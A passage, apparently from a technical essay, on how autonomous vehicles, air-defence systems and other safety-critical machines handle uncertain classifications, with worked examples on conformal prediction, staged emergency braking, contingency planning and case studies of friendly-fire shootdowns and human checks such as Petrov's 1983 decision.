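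Chow's rule gives the lowest average cost if the probabilities are correct. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work showing that the rule performs poorly when the probabilities are badly wrong. The rule also assumes a fixed cost of abstaining, which does not suit a moving car. Stricter thresholds bring diminishing returns, according to *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015). The first labels they reject are about as likely to be wrong as right, but the later ones are mostly right.

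Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of possible labels. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Engineers take labelled examples that the classifier did not train on. For each one, they add up the class probabilities from the highest down until they reach the true class, and record the total. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, they use the 90th-smallest total as the threshold. For a new object, the software adds classes in the same order until their probabilities reach the threshold. If the threshold were 80%, frame 1 would produce the set {vehicle, pedestrian}, because vehicle alone has 45% and adding pedestrian's 40% brings the total to 85%.

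The set contains the true class at least 90% of the time, no matter how poor the classifier is, although a poor classifier needs larger sets. The 90% is an average over all objects, so if nine in ten objects are cars and the rest are pedestrians, the software could reach it by covering 94% of cars and only 54% of pedestrians, unless engineers set a separate threshold for each class. The guarantee also doesn't cover objects that the detector missed entirely.

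### When the guarantee weakens

Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration examples and the new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Video frames are not exchangeable, because neighbouring frames resemble one another and often share the same error. Average coverage of 90% can therefore mean that the prediction sets contain the true class throughout nine encounters and miss it throughout the tenth. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction for Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (2025) discusses the same problem in other data that change over time.

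Changing conditions also break the assumption. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) used a conformal method to choose a camera detector's confidence threshold so that the detector would miss at most 20% of objects on average. With a threshold set on clear days, it missed 28% to 36% of objects at night on the BDD100K driving dataset. In theory, one can loosen the guarantee according to how much the conditions differ, but in practice nobody knows that difference.

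Wrong confidence scores also weaken Bayesian filters and Chow's rule. A detector is well calibrated if, for instance, 80% of its detections with 80% confidence are correct. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) measured the average gap between confidence and actual precision for a camera detector and a lidar detector. The tests used the nuScenes driving dataset and MultiCorrupt, which applies ten kinds of corruption to nuScenes data. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

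| Correction | Camera, normal | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, normal | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Standard, fitted for each class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Also adjusted for unfamiliar data | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

The standard correction, isotonic regression, replaces each confidence score with one that better matches past results. It still helped on corrupted data, but the error left after correction more than doubled for the camera and almost quadrupled for the lidar. The researchers' method also uses how closely an object's internal representation resembles the training data. It added little on the corrupted data but helped more when they fitted the camera detector on Boston data and tested it on Singapore data, where the gap was 3.6 points, compared with 5.1 for the standard correction.

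Small calibration errors grow when a filter combines frames. Suppose a two-class classifier reports 80% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. After five independent frames with the same label, the filter calculates a 0.1% chance of error, when the true chance is about 1.4%.

### "Unknown" as a possible hazard

A classifier with three classes has to divide 100% of the probability among them, even when the object is an armchair that has fallen off a lorry. If each frame scores the armchair as 60% vehicle, 20% bicycle and 20% pedestrian, a Bayesian filter will put the probability of a vehicle at 99% after five frames, and more frames will strengthen the error. Adding an "unknown" class helps if the software can recognise objects that belong in it.

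Researchers call this task out-of-distribution detection. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) explains that lidar tests have typically reused ordinary driving data and treated rare or excluded classes as unfamiliar. The newer STU benchmark tests anomaly detection in lidar data more directly. In examples from STU, *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows its method detecting armchairs, fallen branches, packages and yoga mats, while two older methods wrongly flag tree trunks. Selected examples are weak evidence of how often a method fails, but these show that a detector can mistake familiar objects for unfamiliar ones. A second kind of sensor is a useful backup, because a lidar can measure that something solid is in the road even if no software can identify it.

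The planner must then treat an "unknown" object as one that could be dangerous and could move. In the five-frame example, all three classes are things a car must not hit, so slowing down is justified at frame 1, before the software can tell which class is correct. Uber's software in Tempe instead predicted that an "other" object would stay still. Some current defaults also discount unknown objects. Autoware estimates their velocity but does not pass it on unless an engineer changes the setting, and its module for turning tracks back into detections skips tracks labelled "unknown".

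These defaults may have a good reason, since a bush or a cloud of exhaust can look like a moving object. But the object may still be moving when the software leaves out its velocity. The software could instead pass on the velocity with a wide margin of error, and the planner could decide how much weight to give it based on the object's size and distance from the car's path.

### The cost of too much caution

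A car that treats every doubtful shape as a pedestrian will hardly move. Taylor and colleagues could bring the night-time miss rate back to 20%, but only by accepting 43 to 117 false alarms per image. In the DAWN dataset's images of fog, rain, snow and sand, reaching the same miss rate led to only 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. At night, another sensor would probably help more than a lower threshold.

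The proposed rule lets engineers directly choose λ, the number of false alarms they will accept to avoid one miss. The software then keeps a detection when its probability of being real is at least 1 / (1 + λ). This is the earlier threshold for acting, with a miss treated as λ times as bad as a false alarm. The rule makes the tradeoff explicit, but a conformal guarantee for it is still only planned.

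Software can also reserve extra caution for uncertain cases. Ries and colleagues compared fixed safety margins around detected objects with margins that widen when an object is hard to locate. The adjustable margins fitted up to 19% better, by a standard measure of overlap, without covering fewer objects. When a label is doubtful, a planner can also prepare for several explanations and begin with light braking rather than a strong response.

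### Withdrawing a label

A corrected label is useful only if it reaches every module that used the old one. Suppose the classifier first labels an object a vehicle. The prediction software forecasts that it will continue along its lane, and the planner sets a route around it. If the label changes to "pedestrian" but the planner keeps its old route, the car is still acting on the withdrawn label.

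To prevent this, each label needs a version number, and each prediction or plan should record the version it used. When the label changes, the software can then find and recalculate everything that depended on it. The label should also carry the time of the measurement, because using the time the message was sent can make old data look new. The problem is harder when several machines share information. According to the Journal of Advances in Information Fusion, delays and communication failures can leave separate trackers with conflicting pictures, which is dangerous when they make decisions together. For example, an air-defence battery could still have an object labelled "missile" after the radar that assigned the label has revised it.

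An expiry time on a classification protects the system when a correction never arrives. On Mars Polar Lander, it would have cleared the false touchdown signal that the computer most probably stored. The expiry time has to allow for the system's normal delays. In the vehicle that He and Shi timed, about 0.4 seconds passed on average before planning began, so a limit of 0.3 seconds would have discarded most labels before the planner could use them. Autoware's tracker issues a warning when data are 0.5 seconds late and an error at one second, but a late-data alarm does not identify which earlier labels were wrong.

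When a label expires, the object should become "unknown" rather than disappear. The system should also check any new label before accepting it. On Qantas flight 72, the computers correctly stopped using an old value after 1.2 seconds, but then accepted a false one.

The planner also needs a record of the actions it has started because of the old label, so it can stop those that have not passed their commitment points.

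## First actions that can still be reversed

A system can withdraw a wrong label with little harm only if the action it has already started can be reversed. Engineers can make this possible by splitting a strong action into steps. The system takes the mild steps on weak evidence and delays the irreversible one until it has more evidence. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the most familiar example.

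### Warning, light braking, full braking

An automatic emergency braking (AEB) system usually starts with a warning sound and a red symbol on the dashboard. Many manufacturers add a stage of light braking before full braking. Each step needs stronger evidence than the one before, because a needless warning only annoys the driver, while a needless emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision.

Light braking also gives the system more time to check the label. Suppose a car at 80 km/h (50 mph) detects a doubtful object 53 metres ahead, and its brakes can slow it at up to 8 metres per second squared with no delay. If it holds its speed while checking, it must brake fully after 1.0 second to stop in time. If it brakes at a quarter of g (about 2.5 metres per second squared) while checking, it can put off full braking for almost 1.6 seconds. A lidar with ten sweeps a second can complete five more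 sweeps in the extra time. If the object turns out to be a plastic bag, the car has lost about 14 km/h and can release the brakes.

Braking is sometimes hard to reverse. *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*, an opinion piece in the trucking magazine Land Line, describes how the emergency brakes on Carrie Moore's truck activated falsely while she was driving on a snowy Michigan highway. The truck jackknifed and nearly hit the median. This is one driver's account, but it shows why the mild first step has to depend on the road surface and the vehicle.

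### Crashes prevented and false alarms

Estimates of how many crashes AEB prevents vary widely, partly because they count different things. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* cites Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) estimates of a 50% reduction in front-to-rear crashes and a 25% to 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes. CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) reports a 57% reduction in injury crashes for General Motors (GM) vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024. GM and the University of Michigan based the study on more than 700,000 police-reported crashes. A figure that high probably covers only the kind of injury crash AEB is meant to prevent.

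The measured effects are smaller in insurance claims. Mazda's *New Study Shows Strong, Compounding Safety Benefits* (2026), a press release about an analysis by an insurance research institute, links the company's basic package of AEB and collision warning to 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. Such claims also cover many crashes that front braking cannot prevent.

Nobody has published a comparable rate for false activations. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that the regulator opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks in May 2023 after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road, sometimes to a complete stop in a travel lane, and that the investigation is still open. The complaints don't provide a rate because the distance the trucks had driven and the number of unreported incidents are unknown. Engineers therefore have a fair estimate of AEB's benefits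 but a poor one of the harm from its errors, and they need both to set the braking threshold.

### The US standard and its false-activation tests

In May 2024, NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* sets out the tests. At any speed up to 80 km/h, the car must warn the driver and then avoid touching a stationary vehicle ahead without the driver's help. In tests from 70 to 100 km/h, a test driver or machine also presses the brake one second after the warning, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g. Braking that hard would stop a car from 100 km/h only if the warning came about 4.5 seconds before impact, so in practice the system has to add its own braking. Other tests use pedestrian dummies, and some of these are run in darkness.

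Two tests check for false activation, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers trenches at roadworks, which some sensors can register as an obstacle. In the other, it drives between two stationary vehicles 4.5 metres apart. The system fails either test if it adds 0.25 g or more to whatever braking the driver applies.

Consumer Reports wanted a limit of zero because passengers would notice braking of 0.25 g and it might distract the driver. NHTSA replied that very light braking is hard to distinguish from wind and tyre friction, and is unlikely to cause a crash. The limit allows a staged response, since a car that brakes at just under 0.25 g while it checks the steel plate will pass.

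Several carmakers and industry groups opposed the two tests. They argued that a manufacturer could program a car to pass any specific test, that current sensors no longer make these mistakes, and that two scenes show little about ordinary driving. NHTSA kept the tests as a minimum, to stop known faults from returning, and accepted that no set of tests could cover every false alarm. The industry is right that two scenes show little about ordinary driving, but that is a reason to gather more evidence rather than drop the tests. To show with 95% confidence that a car brakes falsely less than once in 100,000 miles, a manufacturer would need about 300,000 miles of varied driving without any false braking.

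NHTSA considered requiring cars to record any automatic braking that cut their speed by more than 20 km/h. Volkswagen objected that investigators would usually need camera images to judge whether the braking was justified, and that most current vehicles could not store them. The agency left the requirement out.

On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed extending the standard's deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 for major manufacturers and giving small ones until 2032. The 2029 date stands until the agency adopts a final rule. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The agency is also asking the public for data on false braking. Safety advocates call the extension an unnecessary delay, according to CollisionWeek's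 *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026). An industry group has challenged the standard in a federal appeals court. The court put the case on hold in February 2025 while the government reviewed the rule, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

Most new vehicles will have some form of AEB whatever happens to the deadline. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all 20 participating manufacturers have kept a voluntary promise to fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. The dispute is about performance at higher speeds, where early labels matter most. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 48 metres from 100 km/h. At the higher speed, the system has to act on a label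 for an object four times as far away, which the sensors capture in much less detail.

### One plan for each hypothesis

Unlike staged braking, which follows a fixed sequence, contingency planning computes a new first step each time. The car prepares a separate plan for each thing the object might be, and all the plans must begin with the same movements because the car cannot yet tell which one it will need. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 review, traces paths with a shared first segment to 2013 work by Hardy and Campbell.

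Let p_i be the probability of hypothesis i, u_i the sequence of steering and braking commands planned for it, and J_i the cost of that plan if the hypothesis is true. The planner looks for the set of plans that will

minimise p_1 × J_1(u_1) + p_2 × J_2(u_2) + …

subject to two constraints:

- each plan u_i is safe if hypothesis i is true,
- u_i(t) = u_k(t) for every pair of plans at every time t before the branching time t_b.

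The second constraint creates the shared segment. The branching time is the predicted time at which the planner will have enough evidence to choose. In practice, the car carries out only the first part of the shared segment, then recalculates the whole plan with new readings, a method called model predictive control (MPC).

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards an object 30 metres ahead that may be a bag or a child. The car can brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and its sensors should identify the object within one second. If the car planned only for a bag, it would keep its speed. If the sensors then took the full second to identify a child, the car would hit the child at about 14 km/h even with full braking. A car that planned only for a child could stop within the 30 metres by braking steadily at 3.75 metres per second squared from the start, but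 it would also do this for every bag.

We define the contingency plan's penalty as the square of the braking in the first second, plus the square of the later braking if the object is a child. The best plans are as follows, with braking in metres per second squared.

| Probability of a child | Braking in the first second | Later braking for a child | Later braking for a bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | 7.0 | 0 |
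| 20% | 1.3 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 5.0 | 0 |

In all three cases, the car can still stop for a child. At 1%, minimising expected loss alone would mean even lighter braking at first, but the safety constraint requires at least 0.4 because with any less the car could not stop later. The probability affects only how the car divides its braking between the two periods, so the plan is less sensitive to badly calibrated probabilities than a simple threshold would be.

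The example depends on the sensors being able to classify the object in time. If there is a 20% probability that it is a child, the car can wait only about 0.16 seconds beyond the branching time before it can no longer stop. If the label is still uncertain at the branching time, the car must follow the plan for a child.

### How many futures to plan for

The number of joint futures a planner must consider grows quickly with the number of road users. Three vehicles with three possible movements each have 27. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes branch model predictive control (MPC), which minimises the average cost over a tree of such futures. To keep the tree small, the method allows branching only during the first few steps and then follows each branch without splitting it further.

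*Efficient Hybrid Hard--Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty* (2026) calculates a single path instead of a tree. The path keeps a minimum distance from every predicted position of every road user, so the three vehicles add nine sets of constraints rather than 27 futures. This makes the calculation smaller, but the whole path has to be safe whether the object is a child or a bag, so it is more cautious than a plan that can branch. Recalculating often reduces this extra caution somewhat, because the path can change as soon as the software rules out a hypothesis.

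Both methods protect people only in the futures the prediction software supplies. *CoPlanner* (2025) uses a learned model to sample several short first segments, then several continuations of each, and looks for a plan that copes with all the continuations. Sampling can easily miss a rare event. If the probability that a child is present is 1% and the software draws 20 independent futures, there is an 82% chance that none of them contains the child. A planner could avoid this by always including the most dangerous plausible hypothesis, however improbable.

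Sampling also cannot help if the danger is hidden from the sensors. According to *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, most existing methods do not explicitly assess hidden areas. A child behind a parked van produces no detection, so the planner has no hypothesis that includes the child unless it assumes that somebody may be there.

### Acting at the last safe moment

Some systems wait as long as they safely can before acting, with no milder first step. One is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16 fighters in 2014. It continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain and calculates whether an automatic recovery would still clear the ground. When the margin is almost gone, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g. The pilot can override it, and regains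 control once the aircraft is safe.

Its designers delayed the manoeuvre because fighter pilots often dive at the ground on purpose. A system that interrupted an attack or a low-level turn could be dangerous, and pilots would switch it off. An aircraft diving at 45 degrees at 250 metres per second loses about 180 metres of height every second. If it takes one second to roll upright and then roughly 470 metres to level out at 5 g, the recovery has to begin about 650 metres above the ground, plus a safety margin. Starting it at 1,500 metres would take control almost five seconds too early, when an alert pilot might still be about to pull up.

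Waiting also provides evidence about whether the pilot is conscious, because an alert pilot normally pulls up in time. Suppose the pilot has lost consciousness in one dive in 10,000, and an alert pilot fails to pull up in time in one dive in 100,000. If the pilot has not pulled up by the last safe moment, the probability that the pilot is unconscious has risen from 0.01% to about 91%. In the other 9% of cases, the pilot is awake but about to hit the ground and needs the same manoeuvre, so the system does not have to determine which is true.

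The Air Force credits the system with saving several pilots, including some who had lost consciousness. These rescues show that a very late recovery can work, but their number does not indicate how often the system intervened needlessly.

This approach is harder to use in cars than in aircraft. The ground does not move, and an aircraft's computer can estimate fairly well how sharply the aircraft can climb. A car's computer can only roughly estimate the road's grip, and a pedestrian may stop or turn. Karjol and Alawneh's simulation showed that the last safe moment therefore comes much earlier than the average stopping distance suggests. Better estimates of grip or road slope give the car more time to verify its classification.

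### Why no single fallback is safe

When a system cannot classify an event with confidence, engineers often want it to retreat to a safe state. For an automated vehicle, this is the minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state it tries to reach after a failure or crash. But how safe each response is depends on what has happened, which may be what the system could not classify.

| What may have happened | Safer response | Risk of a different response |
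|---|---|---|
| A person may be under the car | Stay still | Any movement may injure the person further |
| A sensor has failed on a fast road | Pull over | Traffic may hit a car stopped in its lane |
| The car has a fault on a level crossing | Keep going until clear | A train may hit the car |
| The software has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle | Continue | Sudden braking may cause a collision |

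The Cruise car's pullover would have been reasonable after a real side impact on a busy road. The Freightliner trucks made the opposite error by stopping in a travel lane, which was dangerous when nothing was there.

The earlier rule for acting can help choose between responses. Suppose that driving on with a person under the car does 100 units of harm, while staying put needlessly on a quiet street does 1. The car should then stay still if the probability that a person is there is above 1/101, or about 1%. On a motorway, where a needless stop might do 20 units of harm, the threshold rises to 20/120, or about 17%.

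Staying still after a collision also lets the car pull over later if the suspected danger turns out not to exist. But waiting alone doesn't make the car safer, and the harm from waiting grows with every second in a live lane. The car therefore needs to use that time to check whether the danger is real, for example with the cameras that point at the ground beside its wheels.

Aircraft and spacecraft often cannot stop, and Hakuto-R could run its engines only while its fuel lasted. Every fallback of this kind has a time limit, so the system needs a second plan for when that time runs out.

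### When there is no useful half-step

The strategies so far all assume that the system can do something mild or wait, but for some actions neither is much use. An airbag that inflates halfway may protect nobody. A lander that halves its thrust will fall if it is still in the air, and may still not settle safely if it is on the ground. An air-defence battery cannot partly launch an interceptor, and if it waits too long, the incoming missile arrives. For these actions, splitting the response into stages may only delay a decision that the system has to make anyway.

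Even when an action cannot be reversed, the steps around it can often still be changed. The Space Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters could not be shut down after ignition, so its designers started the liquid-fuel main engines about six seconds earlier, while the vehicle was still bolted to the pad and the launch could be aborted. Computers checked the main engines during those seconds and could shut them down if anything was wrong, which they did five times.

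An abort window can also come after an action has started. Some interceptors can destroy themselves in flight on command, which moves the commitment point from the launch to the last moment when the command would still protect an aircraft wrongly identified as a missile. Suppose the interceptor takes 20 seconds to reach its target, must be destroyed at least three seconds before that, and needs one second to receive and carry out the command. The crew then has 16 seconds after launch to check the label. Aborting still wastes the interceptor and drops debris, and the window is useless if no new evidence can arrive within those 16 seconds.

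Gathering evidence or preparing to act early helps even when the final action can't be aborted. A missile battery can point a second radar at an object as soon as the first one detects it, instead of waiting until somebody is considering a launch. A car can raise the pressure in its brake lines before it has decided to brake, so the brakes respond sooner if it does. At 40 mph, braking a tenth of a second sooner shortens the stopping distance by about 1.8 metres. Neither step does much harm if the classification is wrong.

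The remaining option is to require stronger evidence before acting. This can have little downside for a lander. If its leg sensors report 100 times a second, requiring ten contact readings in a row delays the shutdown by less than a tenth of a second. The downside is much greater for an interceptor, because a higher threshold lets through more real missiles.

A reliable abort lets the system act on weaker evidence, which can be dangerous. In the earlier example, a wrong launch carried a loss of 100 and a miss carried a loss of 60, so the threshold for launching was 62.5%. Suppose the system now aborts nine in ten wrong launches, with a loss of 2 per abort, and never aborts a correct one. The average loss from a wrong launch falls to 11.8, and the threshold falls to about 16%. If an object has a 20% chance of being a missile, the battery should now launch, because the expected loss is 9.4,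 compared with 12 for holding fire.

If the abort really works only half the time, the expected loss from that launch is about 41, more than three times the loss from doing nothing. Adding the abort and trusting it too much would have made the battery more dangerous. The designers should lower the threshold only after testing how often the whole abort sequence succeeds, including the time it takes to notice that the label was wrong.

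## People as the check on a machine's classification

An abort works only if somebody or something notices in time that the label is wrong, and many systems give this task to a person. To verify the label, the person needs separate evidence, such as a radio call, a view through a window or a list of aircraft due to land, because agreeing with the word "missile" on a screen does not check whether it is correct.

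### The time a person needs

The machine has to detect an object and display it. The person then has to understand the display, obtain independent evidence and decide. The order must reach the weapon or the brakes before the commitment point.

Suppose an object is flying towards a ship at 250 metres per second (all figures here are invented). The ship's interceptor has to hit it at least 5 km away and takes about 6 seconds to get there. Detection takes 5 seconds, display 3, understanding 15, the decision 10 and the launch command 3, a total of 36 seconds. Asking by radio whether a friendly aircraft is in the area takes another 40 seconds.

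| Seconds | Detected at 30 km | Detected at 20 km | Detected at 30 km, three times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| From detection to the last useful launch | 94 | 54 | 27 |
| Left over without the radio call | 58 | 18 | −9 |
| Left over with the radio call | 18 | −22 | −49 |

If the ship detects the object at 20 km, the crew has time to order a launch but not to make the call first. Against the faster object, the crew has no time to decide, so it must authorise the machine in advance to fire or accept the hit. A crew that could not check the machine's classification could still satisfy a rule that only required a person to approve each launch.

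People supervising automated cars often have less time than this to intervene. The operator in Tempe heard an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and Cruise's remote staff connected after the robotaxi had started moving again.

Preparation can shorten some of the steps. An operator who already knows when friendly aircraft are due back and which sensors are faulty needs less time to understand the display and may not need the radio call. The crew of the US cruiser Gettysburg had neither piece of information.

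### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired missiles at two Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea. The jets were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, and the cruiser's crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The two people in the first jet ejected just before the missile struck, and rescuers recovered them. The second missile narrowly missed. The Navy released its investigation a year later (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations*, 2025), with many passages blacked out.

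The cruiser directed air defence for the carrier's group of ships but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the Navy had also cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days. The cruiser's crew took no part in planning that night's air strikes on the Houthis, the Yemeni group attacking ships in the area. Several people in its combat information center, the room from which the crew tracks and engages targets, did not understand when the aircraft would leave and return.

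The strikes began at about 5 pm UTC on 21 December. The Houthis answered with drones and missiles sooner than the crew expected, and commanders switched some of the strike aircraft to defending the ships. As the aircraft later flew back to the carrier, a new shift was taking over in the combat information center.

The crew had several ways to identify a returning jet, but most were impaired. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest account of the faults, and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) gives the timeline.

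| Source of evidence | What it normally provides | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) | A coded reply from a friendly aircraft | Faulty, without the new shift's knowledge |
| Link 16, a shared data network | The aircraft's own report of its position and identity | Down from about 6 pm to just after 9 pm UTC, and unreliable for weeks |
| The cruiser's main radar | A continuous track | Reduced while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the launches |
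| An E-2D radar aircraft | A separate view from above | Radar trouble |
| Voice radio | Word from people who knew the jets were landing | Conflicting information; calls to cease fire ignored or unheard |

The two jets appeared as "unknown". Observers on the cruiser falsely believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed, so enemy missiles seemed the obvious explanation. People seem to have made that classification themselves, as the published findings do not suggest that the computer first labelled the jets as missiles.

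### When a missing reply means nothing

An aircraft that fails to answer an IFF query is suspicious only if the equipment works. Suppose that one in five unidentified objects flying towards the ships is a missile, the rest are friendly aircraft, and a friendly aircraft fails to answer a working system 1% of the time. A missing reply then raises the probability of a missile from 20% to about 96%. If the ship's equipment is broken and shows no replies from anyone, the probability stays at 20%, but a crew that does not know about the fault will be almost certain that the object is a missile.

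This error is especially dangerous when the rules put the burden of proof on the aircraft. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of the same type, wrote that ships under attack had to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". He said one operator had received a valid IFF reply before the radar lost the jet. He said another had recognised the jet's radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer. Eyer relied on unnamed sources and wrote months before the Navy released its findings, so these details remain unconfirmed.

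The investigation does support his general point that the crew had evidence it did not use. It found that "multiple data points" should have identified the jets as friendly, according to The Washington Times (2025). Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes its conclusion that watch crews across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also criticised others on board for not challenging the decision and for relying too heavily on the ship's technology, as Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports.

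The captain's conduct explains only part of what happened. The IFF fault also affected other ships, and a Navy official told reporters that the service had since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system they share. A more careful captain would still have had to decide without knowing that the IFF was broken.

### The second missile

The two launches came within about a minute of each other. At 11:25 pm UTC, a military lawyer on the group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the display had earlier shown a hostile missile. Then somebody said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the group's watch took almost five minutes to order the cruiser to hold or cease fire, according to Air Force Times.

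The group's admiral could overrule the cruiser, and the investigators concluded that he should have prevented the second launch. To do so, he had to notice the error, believe it and speak up in less than a minute. The safeguard would have been stronger if doubt about the first jet had automatically suspended the classification of the second, which the crew had probably misidentified for the same reasons.

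The second jet's crew saw the missile pass one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The military's first public statement mentioned only the jet that the cruiser had shot down.

### Patriot in 2003 and USS Vincennes in 1988

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading for the battery. The jet gave no identification friend or foe (IFF) reply, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and fired in self-defence.

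The board judged the software's criteria for such missiles too broad. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have changed the label as the jet's flight path changed. The crew had little other evidence, because the battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived and its picture of the surrounding airspace was limited. Ten days later, another Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

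In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance. It said that the system operated largely automatically and that operators were trained to trust the software, and it called for more operator involvement. It also pointed out that, with 41,000 sorties flown in airspace watched by about 60 batteries, Patriot could have had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft.

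More human judgment would not have helped on the USS Vincennes, another cruiser with the Aegis system. On 3 July 1988, it shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's recorded data correctly showed the aircraft climbing in a normal airliner's pattern, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them. One had also linked it to a military IFF code, after which others were convinced it was an Iranian F-14 fighter.

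The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The investigators thought that stress and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part, since the crew was already in a gun battle with Iranian boats and expected an air attack. The correct data was available, but someone under fire had to read a changing number and work out whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. The investigators recommended studying a display that would show this directly.

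### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Official statements about a more recent case contain much less detail. According to Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), US Central Command said that three US F-15E jets crashed over Kuwait at 11:03 pm US Eastern time on 1 March 2026, the morning of 2 March in Kuwait, after Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during an Iranian attack. All six crew members ejected and survived. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reports that Congressional Research Service data also list the three losses as friendly fire.

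The first reports assumed that missiles launched from the ground had shot down the three US F-15s, but sources told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had shot down all three. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) reports that Central Command would not comment on that account while the investigation continued, and Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* reports that Reuters could not verify it. Until investigators publish the sequence of events, nobody can tell whether a machine's classification, a person's judgment or both failed.

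### Why Stanislav Petrov had time to doubt

The best-known case of a person rejecting a machine's alarm dates from 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported one US missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches.

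In interviews years later, Petrov said he had expected a real attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, because a handful would only provoke retaliation. He also knew the satellite system was new, and he distrusted it. Staff watching the satellite images could not see any missiles. Ground radars later detected none either, but they could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, so the lack of radar detections in the first few minutes was only weak evidence against an attack.

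The small number of missiles was strong evidence of a false alarm, regardless of the computer's confidence level. Suppose only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. The count then multiplies the odds of a false alarm versus an attack by 50. The warning software could not make this judgment because it had no model of why a country would attack.

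Petrov also had more time than the crews of the ships and the Patriot battery. A missile from the United States would have taken almost half an hour to arrive. He could not launch anything himself, and his superiors could still have changed their assessment if the radars had detected missiles. He had only a few minutes to report, but the commitment point for a Soviet launch came later.

Petrov's success is limited evidence for human checks. He said he had not been certain, and most of the story comes from his own recollections. If the attack had been real, the same reasoning would have deprived his superiors of several minutes of warning.

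### Experiments on trust in machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft, some of them with a computer that was usually right about when to act. Students with the computer missed 41% of the events it failed to report, compared with 3% for students who had only the gauges. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told them the gauges were always right.

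Professional experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.
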